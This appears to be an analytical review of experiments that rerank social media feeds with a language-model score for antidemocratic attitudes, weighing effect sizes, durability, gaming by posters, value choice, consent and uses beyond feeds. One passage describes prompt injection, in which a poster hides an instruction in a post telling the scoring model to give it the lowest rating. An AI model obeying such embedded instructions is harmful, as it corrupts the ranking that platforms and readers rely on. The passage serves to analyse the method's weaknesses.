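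Experiments on real platforms are a reason for caution about the five points. Stray and colleagues report that earlier experiments that switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no effect on polarization, whereas PolitiFeed's chronological feed did as well as downranking. Jia and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. PolitiFeed measured immediate reactions, and it showed only political content, which they cite estimates as putting at about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts. The first reason fits the results of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in which people rated their reactions to individual tweets. Tweets from the engagement-based feed made them feel worse about the other side than chronological tweets did, by 0.17 standard deviations.

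### The field experiment on X

Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day study on X, published in *Science* in November 2025, was a much more realistic test because participants read their own feeds. Of the 1,256 people who completed it in the summer of 2024, 727 were in an experiment that reduced exposure to hostile posts and 529 were in one that increased it. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's order. A browser extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days, then reranked the treatment groups' feeds for seven. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political.

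The main outcome was warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues found these differences from the control groups:

| Experiment | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced exposure | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Increased exposure | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

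Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The result is more convincing because two separate experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the team had predicted. The team detected no difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans.

The effects in the two experiments were surprisingly similar in size, given that the extension moved down about 85 posts per person per day in one and inserted only about 11 in the other. One likely reason is that the inserted posts were more extreme. The software drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics.

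The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of seeing less hostility from the effect of seeing less politics, because every post the extension moved down was political. That would have required another group in which the extension moved ordinary political posts instead. An exploratory analysis suggests that the type of post matters. People whose feeds had a higher share of posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of facts ended the study colder towards the other party.

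The timing may also have affected the results. Jia told Northeastern University that the study ran during a tumultuous period, which included President Biden's withdrawal from the race. The control groups lived through the same events, so those events can't explain the difference between groups, but the effect might be smaller in a calmer month.

The published version's engagement results are less encouraging for platforms than the preprint's. The 2024 preprint reported no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the *Science* paper found that engagement fell slightly among people with cleaner feeds, who spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Jia made her "exciting news for industry" remark in 2024, before this result came out.

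### How long the effects last

Some of the effects on X had weakened by the end of the experiment. In-feed surveys showed a 3.24-degree gain in warmth during the reduced-exposure treatment, compared with 2.11 degrees the day after the treatment ended. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the final survey found no significant change in either emotion.

Research on other ways of reducing partisan animosity gives more reason for doubt. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one-off treatments such as watching an ad or taking a quiz reduce it by an average of 5.4 points, but a 2025 meta-analysis found that such gains fade within two weeks. The five-point reduction on PolitiFeed came from a single session and could easily fade as fast.

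A ranking algorithm acts every time someone opens the app, so a platform needs to know whether its effect survives months of continuous use. The Challenge's results are somewhat encouraging. Stray and colleagues ran their final survey in January 2025, after several months of altered feeds, and found a small reduction in polarization over the whole study period. But none of their rankers used Jia's score, so the result shows that a lasting effect is possible, not that her method would produce one.

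Ranking may also change what people see without changing what they do. William Brady and colleagues reached that conclusion in a two-month feed experiment (Northwestern University, 2026). Brady argues that the change still matters because people base their ideas of their opponents, and of what is socially acceptable, on what they see.

The X experiment does not necessarily contradict the earlier research with Meta, although one commentator for Science Media Centre Spain read it as a direct challenge. The Meta experiments made broad changes, such as switching to chronological order, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Targeting those posts could work even if broader changes do not.

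### Whether less animosity helps democracy

Jia and colleagues chose their construct because it matters to democracy, but the experiments mostly measured how warmly people feel towards the other party. If colder feelings make people more willing to accept violence or stolen elections, a two-degree increase in warmth might be valuable. Stray and colleagues say that polarization weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to political violence, but they acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence for this link.

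The experiments give little reason to assume that support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence will fall just because people feel warmer towards the other party. Downranking reduced animosity in Study 1 but left support for undemocratic practices unchanged. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization but found no effect on support for partisan violence. In the large study from which Jia took her construct, nearly all of the 25 interventions reduced partisan animosity, but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence. These attitudes may take longer to change, or be too rare for small effects to show up.

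The field experiment on X could help here. Its main finding concerns only warmth, but Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed participants on the other seven attitudes before and after the treatment, and they have released the data.

### When posters adapt

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the posts had no reason to care about the score. That would change if a large platform adopted the score. Politicians and news outlets already write for engagement, and they would soon learn what the new ranking rewards.

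Stray and colleagues argue that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because creators would have an incentive to post less divisive material. That is plausible where the score is accurate. If the easiest way to improve a score is to stop insulting people, many posters will stop, and their readers may be better off.

A post's score can fall while the construct it is meant to measure stays the same. Suppose a campaign wants its supporters to reject a defeat. Its first draft calls the other party crooks and says in capital letters that they are stealing the election, and it scores about 20. A calm rewrite with the same demand scores about 11. With a penalty of 0.4 per point, as in the earlier example of a weighted ranking, the rewrite gains 3.6 points, which is more than the predicted engagement of the post about polling hours. The platform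 would record an improvement even though the campaign has become more polite but no less antidemocratic.

Users could also attack the model directly. Jia and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it is supposed to judge. For instance, a user might add a line to a post telling the model to give that post the lowest rating.

A ten-day experiment with 1,256 readers can't reveal any of this, because it gives posters neither the time nor the motive to adapt. The model's .75 correlation with human ratings is good but may not last, because it was measured on posts from January 2023, whose writers were not trying to beat the score. Jia and colleagues recommend closely monitoring the model's ratings in any real deployment. Monitoring would catch the calm rewrite only if human raters judged new posts against the original definitions of the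 eight attitudes, because raters who followed the codebook would miss it just as the model does.

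## Who chooses the values, and whether the method works beyond feeds

Even a perfect measure of antidemocratic attitudes would not settle whether a feed should rank posts by it. Jia and colleagues concede that their method "alone does not determine what values are encoded or who decides". They also warn that bad actors could use the same technique to spread harmful content. In a weighted ranking, a platform would only have to turn the penalty on hostile posts into a bonus. In the field experiment on X, showing people more of these posts made them colder towards the other party.

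### Who could decide

Platforms currently choose the values, because they set the weights. They can act quickly, and they have the data to test a change. Bernstein and colleagues encourage them to take a stance on values, but also ask whether a single CEO should control a whole platform's discourse. The risk of losing revenue can also discourage platforms from making changes. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes internal studies at Facebook and Instagram which found that simple changes to engagement-based ranking could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. According to the paper, the companies closed the teams responsible and never adopted the changes at scale, because advertising revenue fell.

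Scholars have less commercial interest in the outcome and know which measures are reliable. But they are unelected, and knowing how to measure distrust doesn't tell them how much of it a society should tolerate. *Alexandria* criticizes earlier work, including Jia's, for modelling single values that researchers or platforms had picked without asking users. Jia and colleagues call their own approach "top-down" and suggest that bottom-up, participatory processes may suit the choice among many values.

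Users could choose the values themselves. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a platform such as Bluesky offering a "prodemocratic feed" that people can opt into, which would preserve free speech and free choice. Some evidence suggests that people would not use such controls selfishly. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave X users sliders for 19 values, the resulting feeds strengthened values concerned with other people's welfare by 4.47 points on average, and values such as wealth and power by only 1.27. However, the most hostile users probably would not opt into a prodemocratic feed, so it could miss the people who matter most. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, relative to the rest of the population, but somebody would have to set those limits.

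Bernstein and colleagues propose choosing the values through democratic participation, combined with a bill of rights that would presumably protect minorities from the majority's preferences. The proposal is attractive in principle, but they don't describe a procedure, and a platform with users in a hundred countries has no obvious electorate.

Governments have electorates and could bind every platform at once. But a ruling party could define antidemocratic attitudes so that they appear mostly among its opponents. In the United States, the Constitution is also an obstacle. In 2023, Bernstein and colleagues asked whether a platform's choice of values is protected speech, and whether the First Amendment would let the government influence that choice. The Supreme Court partly answered these questions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority treated a platform's curation of its feed under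 its own content standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranked by a societal value may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranked purely by engagement.

A government can also regulate without choosing any values. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) uses the field experiment on X to argue that lawmakers should require platforms to be transparent and give independent researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act already does, without prescribing what algorithms show. This seems the safest role for a government, though Bernstein and colleagues note that publishing a platform's values might also help bad actors game them.

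These arrangements can be combined, so that scholars could supply the measures, a public process could set limits, and users could choose within those limits. The group's experiments did not test anything like this, because the researchers chose the value each time.

### Whether a vetted construct is neutral

A platform that uses a published scale can point to independent research instead of its own opinions, but it still has to decide whether its feed should promote or suppress what the scale measures. Testing a scale shows that it measures something consistently, which doesn't settle that question. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), which is about metrics for assessing the impact of AI, similarly argues that choosing one definition of a value such as fairness over another takes ethical deliberation about what the concept is for, because the way a society uses a concept like justice may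 perpetuate inequality.

Jia's construct includes value choices. For example, it counts opposition to bipartisanship as an antidemocratic attitude, but a voter may reasonably believe that her party has compromised too often and should stop, which many people would call ordinary politics.

The construct is also based on American politics. In their first study, Jia and colleagues asked survey respondents whether their party's governors should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, and whether their party should cut the number of polling stations in areas that support the other side. These questions assume two main parties, elected governors and judges with a known party background. In a country with six parties in parliament, it isn't clear which one is "the other party". In a country whose rulers jail their opponents, hostility towards the ruling party may be a defence of democracy,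 but the codebook would still count it as partisan animosity.

The group recruited American Democrats and Republicans for all its experiments, so the results may not hold even for American independents. Jia's co-author Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI that testing other values and their trade-offs matters even more once the work reaches communities with "different norms and needs".

The score also affects the two American parties unequally. Piccardi and colleagues report that their classifier flagged 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54% of those in Democrats' feeds. This may reflect a real difference in what the two groups see or a bias in the language model, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. Either way, a platform that adopted the score would push down a larger share of the political posts Republicans currently see. The platform could truthfully say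 that the effect on warmth did not differ detectably by party, but many Republicans would probably still object.

Anger is a harder problem. Suppose someone writes, "The Purple Party closed every polling station in my neighbourhood. This is a DISGRACE." The writer is defending voting, but because the post is emotional, it gets a 2 for *support* for undemocratic practices under the codebook's rule, the same rating as an insult with no argument. People who have suffered an injustice have more reason to be angry than people who have not, so a penalty on emotion will tend to fall more heavily on them.

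Moderation systems have already made related mistakes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups who called out racism, repeated the words used against them, and were then found to have broken hate speech rules. A ranking penalty would be milder than removal, but harder to notice and appeal.

Marginalised groups may also need places to talk among themselves. Bernstein and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that such groups lack equal access to the general public debate and so form "counterpublics" where they can gather and find a voice. Engagement-based ranking may help them by connecting like-minded people, but it also makes it easier for hostile outsiders to get attention by harassing them. A group that organises against a party it considers dangerous will produce many posts that express distrust and discourage contact with the other side.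 Using one codebook for everyone would push those posts down even in the feeds of the group's own members.

Some critics doubt that political disagreement is a problem to fix. In *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, Keskintürk (2025) writes that people disagree about politics because they have different ideas about society, and that this is how democracy is supposed to work. He doesn't discuss Jia, and he welcomes the shift in research from disagreement over issues to hostility between parties. His objection therefore has little force against a feed that reduces hatred, but more against the parts of the construct that come close to political opinion, such as opposition to bipartisanship. He also thinks that lasting change has to come from institutions and politicians' incentives, because experiments can't alter dispositions that people form early in life.

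Jia and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They say that a feed should balance multiple values, so that a concern with animosity doesn't crowd out protest and debate. This is sensible, but values can conflict unexpectedly. Bernstein and colleagues note that misinformation spread further when Facebook gave priority to communication between friends. Balancing values also requires weights, which again raises the question of who sets them.

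Jia and colleagues reply, second, that researchers should involve marginalised communities and study the effects on them. Involving these communities could improve the codebook. Raters who had lived through voter suppression, for example, might have wanted a rule that separates anger at an injustice from contempt for opponents.

They point out that current feeds also take sides. That is a reason to prefer explicit values, since people can read and dispute a codebook more easily than a set of engagement weights, but it doesn't show that this particular codebook is fair.

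### Consent and what users notice

Participants in the first PolitiFeed study rated four statements about the site from 1 to 7, including whether it had threatened users' freedom to express themselves and whether it had tried to manipulate them. People who saw content warnings perceived a greater threat to free speech than those who saw any other feed. The differences ranged from d = .57 against the ideologically balanced feed to d = .77 against the feed that removed and replaced posts, far larger than any feed's effect on animosity. Downranking did not raise such concerns. Jia and colleagues think this perceived threat probably explains why the warnings did less to reduce animosity.

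Warnings bothered people more than removal did, which is strange because a reader could see a post behind a warning with one click, whereas removed posts were gone. The most likely explanation is that people can't object to losing a post they never knew about. But the warnings also interrupted reading and implied a judgement about the posts, so this may not be the whole reason.

The field experiment raises the same issue. In the final survey, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Becker concludes that algorithmic effects "operate below conscious awareness". The figure includes the control groups, whose feeds kept X's order, so it is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Still, Piccardi and colleagues add that the remaining participants guessed at changes the intervention hadn't made, so apparently hardly anyone worked out what the extension did.

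Jia has described this as a feature of the design. She told Northeastern Global News that a participant "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". The team removed nothing, as she stressed, but downranked posts could be very hard to reach. The extension calculated how far to move a post with this formula:

offset = position × score × 10

A post in fifth place that expressed four of the eight factors had an offset of 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 places. For the person who wrote it, this is not very different from removal, because participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, and most would have had to scroll through more than a day's worth in one session to find it.

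Researchers have good reasons to withhold details from participants in an experiment, since people who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. Piccardi and colleagues also had approval from a university ethics board, and their participants had agreed to install the extension, were paid and could leave at any time. Ordinary platform users would have none of these protections except the freedom to leave. Piccardi and colleagues reply that platforms already intervene in people's feeds. But engagement-based ranking changes political attitudes as a side effect, whereas this kind of ranking would do so on purpose, and a company that sets out to change how its users feel about a political party should tell them.

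According to Northeastern Global News, Jia hopes the research will help the public understand more about how algorithms influence them and give them some control over their own feeds, but reranking that nobody notices does neither. The experiments don't show whether people would still accept the change if they knew about it, because no group knew that its feed was pushing hostile posts down. A simple test would be to tell half the participants, then compare the two halves on both their sense of threat and the effect on animosity.

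*Alexandria* let people choose the values themselves and watch their X feeds change in response. Many of the 12 users interviewed said it eased their frustration at having so little control. One reported noticing "a big difference" after seeing too much political content and adjusting the settings. People may dislike visible intervention mainly when somebody else has decided on it. If so, an opt-in feed is the best way to offer Jia's ranking openly, despite its limited reach.

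### Other values and other systems

Jia and colleagues suggest applying their method to other values, including mental health and environmental sustainability, to other parts of social media, and to other systems that classify or score content. They tested none of these applications, and each would need a different kind of score and new evidence that the score works.

| Proposed use | What a model would have to score | What researchers would have to check |
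|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked for mental health | How a post is likely to affect a reader's mood or self-image | Readers' well-being over weeks or months, especially among people already at risk |
| Prompts to people writing posts | A draft, and which part of it causes the problem | Whether authors revise, whether the revision helps readers, and whether authors feel censored |
| Notifications | Whether a post justifies an interruption | Whether the selection gives people a distorted picture of events |
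| News recommendation | Whether an article promotes hostility or only reports it | Agreement with human raters on full articles, and whether critical reporting sinks |
| Advertising | An advertisement together with its intended audience | Effects on each audience, and whether some groups stop seeing useful offers |
| Toxicity detection | The harm a comment does to the person or group it addresses | Ratings by members of those groups, and error rates for each community |

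Prompts to authors would be the most visible of these uses, so the reaction to content warnings is a reason to be cautious about them. Toxicity detection carries a different risk, because platforms may delete a toxic comment but would only downrank a hostile post. Jia and colleagues warn that a language model may misread the language of a particular community, and such an error does more harm when it leads to deletion.

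The evidence is strongest for other values in feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 19 values in 4,562 posts from X and compared its ratings with human ones. The model was off from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while individual human raters were off by 1.07. The *Alexandria* team checked 12 of their 78 values and found that a smaller model was right 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present. Language models can recognise many values in posts about as well as a typical person.

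But recognising a value in a post is different from predicting how the post affects readers. A happy holiday photo expresses pleasure but may make a lonely reader feel worse. Jia's codebook also covers only what a post contains, such as name-calling or support for violence, so the PolitiFeed experiments were needed to test whether readers' attitudes changed. Neither of the later projects measured whether a feed full of caring posts made anyone more caring or less lonely. A mental-health feed would need experiments like PolitiFeed's, and Jia and colleagues recommend starting with posts that people have rated by hand before automating anything.

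Some values don't fit a method that scores each post separately. The *Alexandria* team began with 145 values from earlier research and dropped 34, some because a single post can't show them. One of these was "diversity of content", which is a property of a whole feed. Diversity is among the values that Jia and colleagues hope to encode, which would require an objective that scores combinations of posts. Participants also named values that the library lacked, including "queerness" and "ally-ship", which suggests that even a long list drawn from published research can leave out what matters to particular communities.

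### Chatbots

A chatbot writes its own text, so a social-science measure would have to score the model's answers, perhaps over a whole conversation. Davies and colleagues argue that social scientists should take part at every stage of building such models. They object to the common practice of paying crowdworkers to rate answers and calling the result "human values", because values vary between individuals and cultures. Their position paper doesn't test whether an established scale would do better.

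*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) goes further by using social science to evaluate models. It rewrites some of the basic values from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which also underlies the sliders for X, to apply to AI agents. For example, Schwartz describes tradition as a goal that a person may hold, and the benchmark turns it into a statement of what "an Agent should" do. This shows that researchers can adapt an established theory to evaluate AI, but it also changes what the theory is about. Psychologists have tested Schwartz's values as descriptions of what people care about, and that research can't establish how a chatbot should behave.

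Jia has also worked on training language models. Khoury College of Computer Sciences lists papers she co-wrote in 2022 and 2024 on aligning models through text edits and simulated social interactions, a separate line of work from turning survey scales into objectives. Her listed papers from 2026 are about how experts judge AI fact-checks and how women's health apps use personal data.

Using a score like Jia's to train a chatbot would be riskier than using it to sort posts. A feed can only reorder what people have already written, but training would reward a model for any text that scores well, including a calm, polite argument for ignoring an election result. Researchers would first have to correct the codebook's emphasis on tone.
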